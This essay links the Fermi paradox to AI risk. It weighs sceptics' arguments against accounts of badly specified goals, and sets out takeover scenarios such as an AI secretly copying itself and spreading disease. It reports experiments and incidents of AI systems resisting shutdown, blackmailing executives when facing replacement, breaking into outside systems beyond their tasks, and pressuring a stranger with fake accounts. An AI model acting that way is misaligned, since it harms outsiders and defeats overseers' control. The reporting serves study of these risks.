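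Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, reply that they need to show only a non-negligible chance of continued growth. They doubt that findings about cities apply to civilisations, and note that even cities vary. In Indian cities, for instance, crime grows more slowly than population. Governments can also learn from crises elsewhere, perhaps with help from AI. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half flourished, so what looks like the collapse of a civilisation may be a local reorganisation.

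Distance is another problem for the burnout theory. In the theory, growth outpaces population because people are in frequent contact, but people at stars ten light years apart would wait 20 years for a reply, so they could hardly belong to one global city. If a civilisation launched a few self-replicating probes before it burned out, its colonies would be largely unaffected by the mechanism.

Collapse can give a planet more chances to expand into space. Wong and Bartlett expect survivors, or another species, to rebuild and enter the same cycle. If a planet could recover every time and each cycle took 100,000 years, it would go through 10,000 cycles in a billion years. If each cycle had a one in a thousand chance of launching probes, the chance that none would do so is about 0.005 per cent. Awakening does not rule out expansion either, because a civilisation that values stability might still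 want a backup at another star. Wong and Bartlett say there is no evidence for their hypothesis yet, and they accept that there may be a way past the barrier.

### Waiting for a colder universe

An advanced civilisation might have a reason to do almost nothing for a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. They assume that advanced civilisations want to do as much computing as possible, because most things they might value, from knowledge to happy minds, involve processing information. A computer that erases one bit of information at temperature $T$ must spend at least

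$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can do most of their work without erasing anything, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

The background temperature of the universe is about 3 degrees above absolute zero and should fall to its final level, near $3 \times 10^{-30}$ degrees, in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule of energy could then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues expect the gain to be smaller in practice but still astronomical. A patient civilisation would therefore gather its resources and then stay dormant until the universe cools.

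Sandberg and colleagues assume that a sleeping civilisation first expands over a large region, so it does not stay at home. They say that sleepers who never expanded would not explain the silence, because impatient civilisations could still be visible. They recognise that a single unusual civilisation, or a group within one, could invalidate any explanation that relied on everybody behaving alike.

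Their solution is that a sleeping civilisation would leave machines on guard to protect its resources, and these might stop newcomers from launching self-replicating probes. If one early civilisation controlled a large enough region, everyone inside it would seem to have chosen not to expand. This is one of the few explanations that could meet the no-exceptions requirement even with a very large $N$, since the guards would stop any civilisation that tried to expand. It also requires that at least one civilisation has already expanded and that its guards are near enough to stop us.

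Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical reason for waiting. The energy needed to erase a bit depends on temperature only if the computer has to release its heat into the cold background of space. But it can put the disorder somewhere else. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasing and release its waste heat into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits a civilisation can erase this way depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the background temperature, so it loses nothing by starting today.

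Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. Until then, the cooling of space is another reason to expand. The civilisation could use even matter that is useless today to build walls for enormous containers of background radiation. The radiation inside would stay warm while space outside cooled, and the civilisation could later run engines on the temperature difference.

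The disagreement also affects what we should expect to see. Sandberg and colleagues count mainly mass and energy as resources, and a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light, so a dormant civilisation loses little by leaving the stars burning. If the scarce resource is instead the difference between hot and cold, every star that shines into empty space wastes some of it, and a careful civilisation would want to intervene. The objection seems right, and it removes the main reason for thinking that very different civilisations would all choose to wait.

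### Hiding from others

Civilisations might also keep quiet because they are afraid. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) discusses two versions of this idea. Intelligent species may stay quiet because they worry about what a signal could attract, or evolution on a cosmic scale may wipe out species that draw attention to themselves. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* made a similar idea famous.

Caution alone would not keep every civilisation at home, because some would be careless, badly informed or confident that they could win. Selection is a better explanation because it doesn't require every civilisation to be careful, but it does require somebody to destroy the careless ones quickly. Suppose the nearest hunter is 1,000 light years away and its weapons travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The hunter would notice the new civilisation after 1,000 years, and its weapon would take another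 10,000 to arrive. By then, probes that take 1,500 years for each hop of ten light years would have spread about 70 light years, a region containing thousands of stars.

To stop every expansion, the hunters would need weapons or sentries near most of the stars where a civilisation might arise, so they would have had to expand first. In the discussion of Raiden's essay, turchin suggests that an AI could instead broadcast messages that infect any AI able to read them. This would need fewer outposts but would miss any civilisation that never listened.

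Fear of discovery is also a weak reason to stay at home. Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, which a distant astronomer could take as a sign of life. A civilisation on a similar planet can turn off its radio transmitters, but it can't easily hide the oxygen its plants produce. If it feared an attack on its home planet, it might want small, quiet outposts around other stars.

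Hiding therefore explains why we see no expansion better than it explains why there would be none. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for quiet visitors by searching detailed images of the Moon for alien objects. One confirmed object would prove that alien technology had reached the Moon, but if the search found none, we would still know little about probes elsewhere.

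### Fear of creating rivals

A civilisation that doesn't fear aliens may still fear its own probes. Tipler argued that self-replicating probes should have reached us. In letters to *Physics Today*, which Science Frontiers summarised in 1982, readers objected that radiation might change the probes' programs, and that the altered machines might come to treat their makers as competitors. A wise civilisation might therefore never build them. The AI guarding the statue had a similar reason to distrust its own copies.

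Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that if colonies at billions of stars govern themselves and slowly diverge, it is statistically inevitable that some will go badly wrong, even if the risk at each star is very low. A rogue colony might create enormous suffering, or even destroy the universe if physics allows it. Punishment from another galaxy would arrive millions of years too late to prevent the harm.

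Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI strong enough to enforce a few rules on the colony the probe founds. One rule would be that no further probe may leave without a copy of this AI. Forethought would delay expansion until people had thought carefully about the rules, but it doesn't conclude that everyone should stay at home. Even a delay of thousands of years makes no difference on the timescale of a galaxy.

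The guards could fail too. If they were all identical, one fault could affect every colony, but using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules. Some civilisations might stay at home because they couldn't find such guarantees.

But those civilisations would also have to keep everyone else at home, which also takes reliable control. Guarding one planet is easier than guarding billions of star systems, so some civilisations could enforce a ban even if they couldn't expand safely. To explain the silence, nearly all civilisations would have to be in this position and stay in it. They would also have to fear their own probes more than they feared someone else launching probes first.

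### AI that fails after destroying its makers

An AI that kills its makers might stay at home without choosing to, because it stops working. If it released a deadly germ before it could run power stations and chip factories by itself, the power would soon fail and its hardware would wear out. An AI that planned ahead would keep its makers alive until it could replace them, so this is more likely to happen to one that kills them by accident or while fighting a war for somebody.

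Advanced AIs might also destroy one another in wars or be destroyed by disasters that new technology causes, as a reader of *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* points out. Or an AI might expand its industry so carelessly that it wrecked the planet its machines depended on. But an AI might still have enough industry to launch something into space before it was destroyed, and a war would give it a reason to try.

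Raiden describes a failure of the AI's own mind. Its goals might contradict one another, or change whenever it examined them. Most such systems would crash harmlessly, but developers trying to make them stable might create one that became very powerful before it broke down. It could then destroy its makers and itself. Raiden compares such an AI to humans, who have gained great power despite serious flaws in their reasoning.

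Turchin replies that such an AI could launch unchanging probes before it failed. If even one AI succeeded, the explanation would no longer hold. Raiden answers that most goals would not require such probes, because an AI that wanted to expand would normally lead the expansion itself. An increasingly unstable AI would also gain access to many destructive technologies before it could build a working probe. And a probe clever enough to settle other stars might have the same flaw as the AI that designed it.

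The first of these answers is the weakest. An AI that expected to last would not need probes that could work without it, but one that suspected it was breaking down might well have a use for them. The point about timing is stronger. On any planet, not just ours, killing everyone is easier than building a self-replicating probe, so early failure is a plausible shared reason for civilisations to stay at home.

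For every civilisation to stay at home, their AIs would still have to fail extremely consistently. Turchin finds it implausible that 100,000 AIs would all fall into the same trap, while Raiden would not be very surprised if none of them launched a successful probe. If their failures were independent, each AI would need less than about a seven in a million chance of success for it to be as likely as not that none succeeded. Raiden suggests that unstable AIs of different designs might all come to behave alike, which would make their failures less independent, but offers no evidence that they would.

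Failed AIs also don't explain why the other civilisations are silent. Turchin notes that some of the makers might survive and expand later. Another reader, James Miller, thinks the filter is more likely to be something nobody fears, because some species would be afraid of AI and might decide not to build it. Raiden replies that such a species might trust a convincing proof of safety that had a hidden flaw. But a species that never built advanced AI could still launch probes, since Freitas's design needed only basic AI. AI that fails after killing its makers could explain many dead planets, but it can explain the whole silence only if almost no civilisation avoids or survives it.

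### One civilisation and all of them

As far as we know, a civilisation with AI could expand into space but wouldn't have to. It could choose a stable life at home, live under a lasting ban on expansion, or lose its machines before they could launch anything. How likely it is to expand depends on who decides and how long they last. Expansion is much more likely if many independent groups can launch probes over millions of years, or if a durable AI with an open-ended goal controls the planet. If we know only that a civilisation has AI, nobody has good grounds for a numerical estimate of how likely it is to expand.

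It can be nearly certain that some civilisation would expand, even if each one is unlikely to. In 1998 Hanson gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting an explosive expansion within the next million years. If the chance were exactly one in a thousand, humanity would almost certainly not expand. But if a million civilisations had the same chance, about a thousand of them would expand, and the galaxy would have filled long ago.

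So the silence is strong evidence against a galaxy in which many civilisations could expand visibly and each decided independently whether to. It doesn't show that a typical civilisation would expand, or that a typical AI would after killing its makers. A prediction that an AI built on Earth would spread to other stars should be based on that AI's goals and abilities. We can infer almost nothing about what it would do from the fact that one AI in a million would be enough to fill the galaxy.

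## Does a dangerous AI have to be like a human?

What an AI would do with a planet depends on its goals and abilities. Many sceptics think that because humans want to survive and often want to rule, they wrongly expect the same of any clever machine. If the sceptics are right, an AI takeover is very unlikely unless somebody deliberately builds those desires into a machine. The same may be true of an AI spreading through the galaxy.

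### Five traits

Whether an AI needs a given human-like trait depends on which event we have in mind.

| Trait | Needed for an AI catastrophe? | Needed for an AI takeover? | Needed for expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | No | Probably | Only to design the first probe |
| Lasting goals | No | Probably | No, if the probes simply keep copying themselves |
| Drive to survive | No | No, but the AI must keep itself running | No, but the probes must keep themselves working |
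| Wish to dominate | No | No | No |
| Consciousness | No | No known reason | No known reason |

General intelligence is the ability to handle as wide a range of problems as people can. A narrow program that designed germs could help somebody kill everyone, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. Taking over a planet is harder, because the AI would have to run power stations and factories while people fought back. A collection of specialised systems might manage it together, though. Expanding into space requires somebody to design the first self-replicating probe, but the AI's makers could do that. The probes need only enough skill to mine and build.

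An AI could kill its makers without having a lasting goal, meaning an aim that persists over years and across many tasks. It might release a microbe to eliminate a crop pest, finish its work in an afternoon and stop, and the makers might still die. A takeover has to last, so something must permanently stop the makers from regaining control. That would probably be an AI with a lasting goal, although a network of automatic weapons that nobody could approach might also do it. Expansion through the galaxy takes millions of years, but nothing has to plan that far ahead, just as bacteria spread over the whole Earth without aiming to.

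### Intelligence without ambition

Most of the sceptics' case concerns the drive to survive and the wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Clever individuals rose in the group and had more offspring. But intelligence only helps an animal reach its goals, as horns or claws do. The goals come from natural selection, which gave even the simplest organisms instincts for survival. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop such instincts.

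Other animals can be intelligent without seeking dominance. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, and they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans are also intelligent but mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

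The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same distinction a year earlier in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. Pinker also sees intelligence as a collection of skills, each suited to certain problems, and doubts that it is a single quantity that could grow without limit. He thinks that a machine would have to learn about the world slowly, by interacting with it, and that even a brilliant AI would depend on people for electricity, materials and new chips.

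Pinker's point about chips still holds, but some of his argument has dated. He described the AI systems of 2018 as narrow experts with little ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and knew of no project to build general AI. General-purpose models now work alone for more than a day on a single open-ended problem.

The sceptics are right that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate. Bostrom agrees, because his orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Zador and LeCun find this reassuring because we can choose an AI's goals, but Bostrom worries that we may choose badly and that the AI's intelligence will not correct the mistake. He also argues that an AI without any survival instinct might keep itself running because that would help it achieve its goals.

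### Machines without real motives

The philosopher John Searle went further in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a computer only manipulates symbols according to rules, so a chess program doesn't want anything in the way that a thirsty person wants water, even if we say it wants to win. Searle accepted that somebody could program robots to kill every human they recognised. But he thought it unrealistic that machines would set out to destroy us from beliefs and desires of their own, because in his view they have none.

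Even if Searle is right, the chess program will beat most people who play against it, and the easiest way to predict its moves is to ask what would help it win. The warehouse program will still find another supplier when one fails. Both are agents, whether or not they feel any desire for the outcome. Searle's argument may show that we couldn't blame a machine for a catastrophe, but it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely.

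Other sceptics draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people are special because they can create new explanations. On this view, Darwin arrived at the theory of evolution by guessing an idea that wasn't in any data, including measurements of beaks, and then testing it. The sceptics infer that language models, which learn to predict text from existing text, can't do the same.

They then argue that AI is no great threat in either case. If an AI can't create explanations, people can always invent a defence it can't anticipate. If it can, it is a person, so it can learn from criticism, including moral criticism, and has much to gain from working with other creative minds. Conflict would arise mainly if we tried to imprison it.

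This reasoning is much weaker against quick or unnoticed harm than against an AI that has to win a long contest of invention. The plague bacterium cannot think, but in the fourteenth century it killed at least a third of the people in Europe, long before anybody understood how to stop it. A machine with no ideas of its own could also use published ones. An AI that counted as a person would not necessarily be kind, since creative people have invented nerve gas and planned genocides.

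Expansion needs even less creativity. One good probe design is enough, whoever came up with it. If probes can copy themselves reliably, later generations don't have to invent anything, except perhaps to solve a problem the designer didn't foresee.

### A badly specified aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discussed the projection of human traits onto machines in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He recalled old science fiction magazine covers on which a monster from another planet carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given human sexual attraction to a creature that had evolved completely separately from humans. Assuming that a machine will crave power is a similar mistake.

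But an AI without such cravings could still be dangerous. The AI Yudkowsky describes neither hates nor loves people, but would kill them because it can use their atoms for something else. Assuming that a machine is harmless because it lacks human motives also treats it as a kind of human, since it is people who usually wipe out others because they hate them, fear them or want their land.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a smaller example in a public exchange with LeCun and Zador about their article. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a chance $p$ that a person will switch it off on the way. It delivers the coffee with probability $1-p$ if it leaves the person alone, and for certain if it disables the person first. The robot will therefore disable the person if it can, even if $p$ is one in a million, although it has no instinct for survival and no wish for power.

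LeCun replied that competent designers would add further terms to the robot's objective, and would keep correcting it as problems appeared. Suppose that delivering the coffee earns one point and disabling a person costs $h$ points. The robot will then leave the person alone as long as

$$h > p.$$

This works well for any harm the designers foresee, but Russell is concerned about the harms they miss, especially if the AI is better than they are at finding ways round the rules.

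Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley had already described a different remedy, in which the robot is unsure what people want. Let $U$ be the value of its plan to the person with the switch. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects a value of $E[U]$. If it leaves the switch alone and the person stops only bad plans, it expects

$$E[\max(U, 0)],$$

which is never lower. For example, if a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, going ahead regardless is worth 2 on average, while leaving the decision to the person is worth 6. A robot that wants what the person wants therefore has a reason to allow the person to switch it off. The result depends on the person knowing a bad plan when they see one, but it shows that even a capable agent with a goal need not protect itself against its makers.

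Pinker thinks stories about AIs with badly specified aims are self-refuting. In one, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. He argues that for this to happen, people would have to be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and the AI would have to be able to master physics but not understand a simple request. In his view, intelligence includes choosing well between conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means. Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist, makes a related complaint about Russell's book *Human Compatible* in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She thinks discussions of superhuman AI rely on flawed intuitions about what intelligence is.

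Pinker is probably right that a very intelligent AI would understand the request. But his own distinction between intelligence and motivation implies that it could understand what people want without wanting the same thing, as a confidence trickster does. The warehouse program could know that its owners hoped to sell the goods and still try to keep the shelves full, because its training rewarded full shelves.

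His point about testing is harder to dismiss. Engineers build most technology step by step and fix what goes wrong. How well this protects us depends on whether tests reveal dangerous behaviour before a mistake becomes too large to fix.

### Consciousness and the silent sky

Neither side's argument in that debate requires machines to be conscious, that is, to have experiences. Consciousness matters more to Dougan, who infers from the absence of any sign of other civilisations that machines will not become conscious. This inference treats consciousness as a condition for expansion into space. The absence is evidence about consciousness only if conscious machines are more likely to expand than unconscious ones.

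Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on this. Imagine a single old civilisation whose machines were equally likely to be conscious or unconscious. Let $a$ be the chance that conscious machines would have reached us by now, and $b$ the same chance for unconscious ones. Given that nothing has arrived, the chance that the machines were unconscious is

$$\frac{1-b}{(1-a)+(1-b)}.$$

If $a$ is 90 per cent and $b$ is zero, as Dougan assumes, the silence raises this chance from 50 to about 91 per cent. If $b$ is 80 per cent, the chance rises only to 67 per cent. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the silence is not evidence about consciousness, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

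$b$ would be zero if machines stopped once nobody needed them, as Dougan expects, but a machine stops only when it runs out of power, breaks down or reaches the end of its instructions.

A sudden stop is less likely under Dougan's own forecast. If women have 1.35 children each on average in the long run, the population falls to ten million in about 2549, ten thousand in 3002 and a thousand in 3154. The last person dies in about 3607. Over those centuries, machines would have to take over more and more of the work, including maintaining other machines. A thousand people can't staff the mines, power stations and chip factories of an advanced civilisation, so by then the machines must either run almost everything by themselves or have already broken down. If they do run everything, the death of the last person makes little practical difference to their operation.

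Such machines might still stay on Earth, because keeping a city running doesn't require launching probes. But they could go to other stars without experiencing anything if they had been instructed to secure supplies for the future, or if somebody had started a probe programme in 2400 and never cancelled it. Consciousness wouldn't by itself make them leave, since elephants are very probably conscious and have no interest in colonising space.

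### How current models behave

Experiments can show which traits accompany harmful behaviour in current AI systems. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether language models resist shutdown. It gave the models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. The models could allow the shutdown, or interfere with it and finish the problems. In more than 100,000 trials, several of the thirteen models sometimes interfered, and some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite explicit instructions not to.

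A drive to survive would produce this behaviour, but so would a strong tendency to finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the experiment with clearer instructions, which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems. The models they tested then stopped resisting. Unclear instructions therefore probably explain much of the early result, but not all of it, because some models still resisted after Palisade made its own instructions stricter.

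Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied conflicts between goals in the same year. It gave sixteen models from several developers control of e-mail accounts at invented companies. Some models learned that their company planned to replace them, and others that its plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions. Either discovery was enough to make some models act against the company. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left few harmless ways to reach the goal. In a variation, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

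In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for similar failures in simulations with models from six developers. Such experiments are designed to provoke harmful behaviour, so they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

Real incidents avoid some of these problems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four took place during cybersecurity tests, in which the model had to break into an invented target and retrieve a secret piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

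In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site from which programmers download code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real after only about one in every hundred actions.

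The researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes. At one point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model admitted the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. Telling the model plainly that it was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In what Anthropic calls a momentum effect, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

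The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but carried on in most replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems, which is hard to explain by a drive to survive.

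Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other AIs and no attempts to hide evidence. It describes recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning about whether anyone would be harmed.

In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

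Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this attack in a simulation. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the model continues from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers added up to sixteen statements to this summary, suggesting or stating that the stranger was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all sixteen, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs.

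The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The rate was 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 per cent or less for the other four. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning was usually about practical obstacles. For several other models, including GPT-6 Astra, the reasoning was mainly that the attack was harmful or not allowed.

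These rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently if the results were real. The newest Claude models attacked least, but they also suspected more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. They may have improved, or only become better at recognising tests.

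Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably motivated by completing its task, and they suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them continue. If so, these incidents fit Yudkowsky's and Russell's account better than the sceptics'. The models broke into strangers' computers without any sign of hatred or ambition, and neither evidence of harm nor a recent reminder reliably stopped them. They had general skills and a goal that lasted for a day or so. Nobody knows whether they were conscious, but neither explanation requires it.

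The incidents also partly support Pinker. Nobody died, the developers found the fault, and later models attacked less often in the same kinds of test. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. All the models were working on a task that required hacking, with safeguards removed, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

None of this suggests that such a model would expand into space. Mythos 5's longest effort ended when the session ran out of time, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing any goal that would outlast the test. An AI could do a great deal of damage in this way and then stop because it had no further goal.

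### What models learn from human writing

The sceptics' argument from evolution has a gap that was easier to overlook in 2019. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but they learn from text written by people, who did. That text often describes people who cling to life, take revenge or seize power, and it includes stories in which machines do the same. A model that learns to continue such text may also learn to behave like the characters in it.

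Some AI behaviour does resemble human behaviour. Anthropic describes an AI agent that proposed a change to a free software project. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. A person who did this would seem to be acting out of wounded pride. Mythos 5's excuses resemble those of people who have already committed to a plan. It also admitted possible harm more often in what researchers told it was a private note, in 27 per cent of cases rather than 13 per cent.

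A 2025 experiment shows how easily training can lead an AI to express a wish to dominate. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention power or hatred. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, and some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. One explanation is that the model had already learned how villains behave from its original training text, and the flawed code led it to act like one.

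Similar behaviour can have different causes, though. A model may write an angry post because angry posts often follow rejection in its training text, without any lasting resentment. Mythos 5's excuses could come from human writing, or from training that rewards finishing tasks. Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias did not increase during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success, so it is somewhat less likely that those rewards produced it.

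An AI that learns from human writing could acquire a drive to survive or a wish to dominate, even if nobody intended it to and it didn't need either for any other goal. But learning from people doesn't necessarily make an AI more dangerous, because human writing is also full of kindness, guilt and second thoughts, and a model can learn those too.

If other civilisations train AI on their own writing, their AI may resemble them. A species that lived quietly in burrows might produce an AI with little interest in other stars. An AI trained on human writing might have more interest, because that writing includes many stories about settling the galaxy.

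## Which AI catastrophes have researchers described, and what would each leave behind?

Researchers have described many kinds of AI catastrophe. In arguments about AI and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, people usually imagine only one, in which a single AI kills its makers and takes over their planet. In several of the others no AI has aims of its own, and in some nearly everybody stays alive. These catastrophes would leave behind anything from a machine civilisation to a dead planet, and only some of those remnants could spread to other stars.

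### Sorting the disasters

Early writers on AI risk mostly worried about a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal. In 2018 the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that AI could cause catastrophe in many different ways. An AI might escape from its developers, or they might free it to make more money. It might seize power in a single move, or gain it over decades as people let it make more decisions. It might also do terrible harm without being able to take over.

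The number of routes affects how large the risk is. If there are five independent routes and each has a two per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%.$$

Closing one route completely would lower this only to about 7.8 per cent.

Two years later, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger published a classification of several dozen scenarios, sorted mainly by how powerful the AI has become. A weak AI might cause a disaster when someone uses it as a weapon, a stronger one while escaping its developers' control, and an even stronger one by pursuing a flawed goal after taking over. They also included AIs that take over and then break down.

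Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort disasters by who is responsible for them:

1. Many people built the AI, and nobody in particular is to blame.
2. The AI has a much bigger effect than its creators expected.
3. The creators expected a big effect, but a good one.
4. The creators know that the AI will do harm as a side effect, and carry on.
5. Criminals use AI to do harm deliberately.
6. Governments use it in war or against their own people.

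*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA* does not explicitly consider the killing of everyone. All three classifications sort disasters mainly by how they come about, which helps people who want to prevent them. But whether a civilisation expands into space depends on who or what is still working after the disaster.

### AI systems that take control

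The most carefully stated argument for an AI takeover comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He breaks it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

1. People become able to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, makes plans, and understands what it could do with power over humans (65 per cent).
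2. They have strong incentives to build and use it (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power than to build AI that has the tendency but still looks attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40 per cent).
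6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying these gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05,$$

or about five per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than ten per cent. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, so their main use is to show where people disagree.

On the fifth premise, Carlsmith originally thought that people would more likely than not keep or regain control, even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. Companies might recall products, and governments might agree to ban some systems. But these efforts could fail if AI improved too quickly, if safe systems were much less useful than risky ones, or if a system behaved well until resistance was hopeless.

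An AI could gain power by earning money, hiring or threatening people, influencing politics or developing weapons. It could also rely mostly on peaceful means, such as selling things people want. It could do this without hating anyone, and it might leave people alive if they didn't threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. Carlsmith also considers a compromise in which people share power with AI systems they can no longer remove, but doubts that it would last if those systems had long-term goals.

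Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain. In their 2025 book, they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Developers train an AI without choosing its goals directly, so in their view it will end up with strange goals that nobody intended. If it is also much cleverer than people, it will find a way to achieve them. In the book's illustrative story, an AI secretly copies itself, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads a disease that makes people depend on AI even more. Once it no longer needs people, it uses up the Earth and expands into space by sending probes to other stars.

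In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how AI systems could take over without any one of them directing it. Training selects behaviours that score well, and a system that seeks influence may score very well because looking helpful is a good way to gain influence. Over time, such systems could spread through companies, armies and governments. In his scenario, a war, cyberattack or natural disaster then causes instability, and a few systems stop cooperating. That makes it riskier for the others to wait, and soon so many have failed at once that people can't recover.

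This would leave a planet with many AI systems that had different goals. They might fight until none was left, or reach an agreement. If even one of them aimed to expand into space and the others couldn't stop it, it could launch the first probe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt all of these accounts. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish intelligence from power, and say that people decide how much power a system gets. Like Pinker, they expect people to test an AI before giving it control of anything dangerous, so people should find out early if it follows instructions in a disastrously literal way.

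That is a good answer to the paperclip story, in which an AI receives enormous power without having earned any trust. It works less well against an AI that behaves while people are watching, because a long record of good behaviour would persuade them to trust it. An AI also doesn't always need permission. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems without authorisation, though they were nowhere near being able to take over.

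### Weapons in human hands

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) name four sources of danger: malicious use, competition, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. Only the last requires an AI that escapes control.

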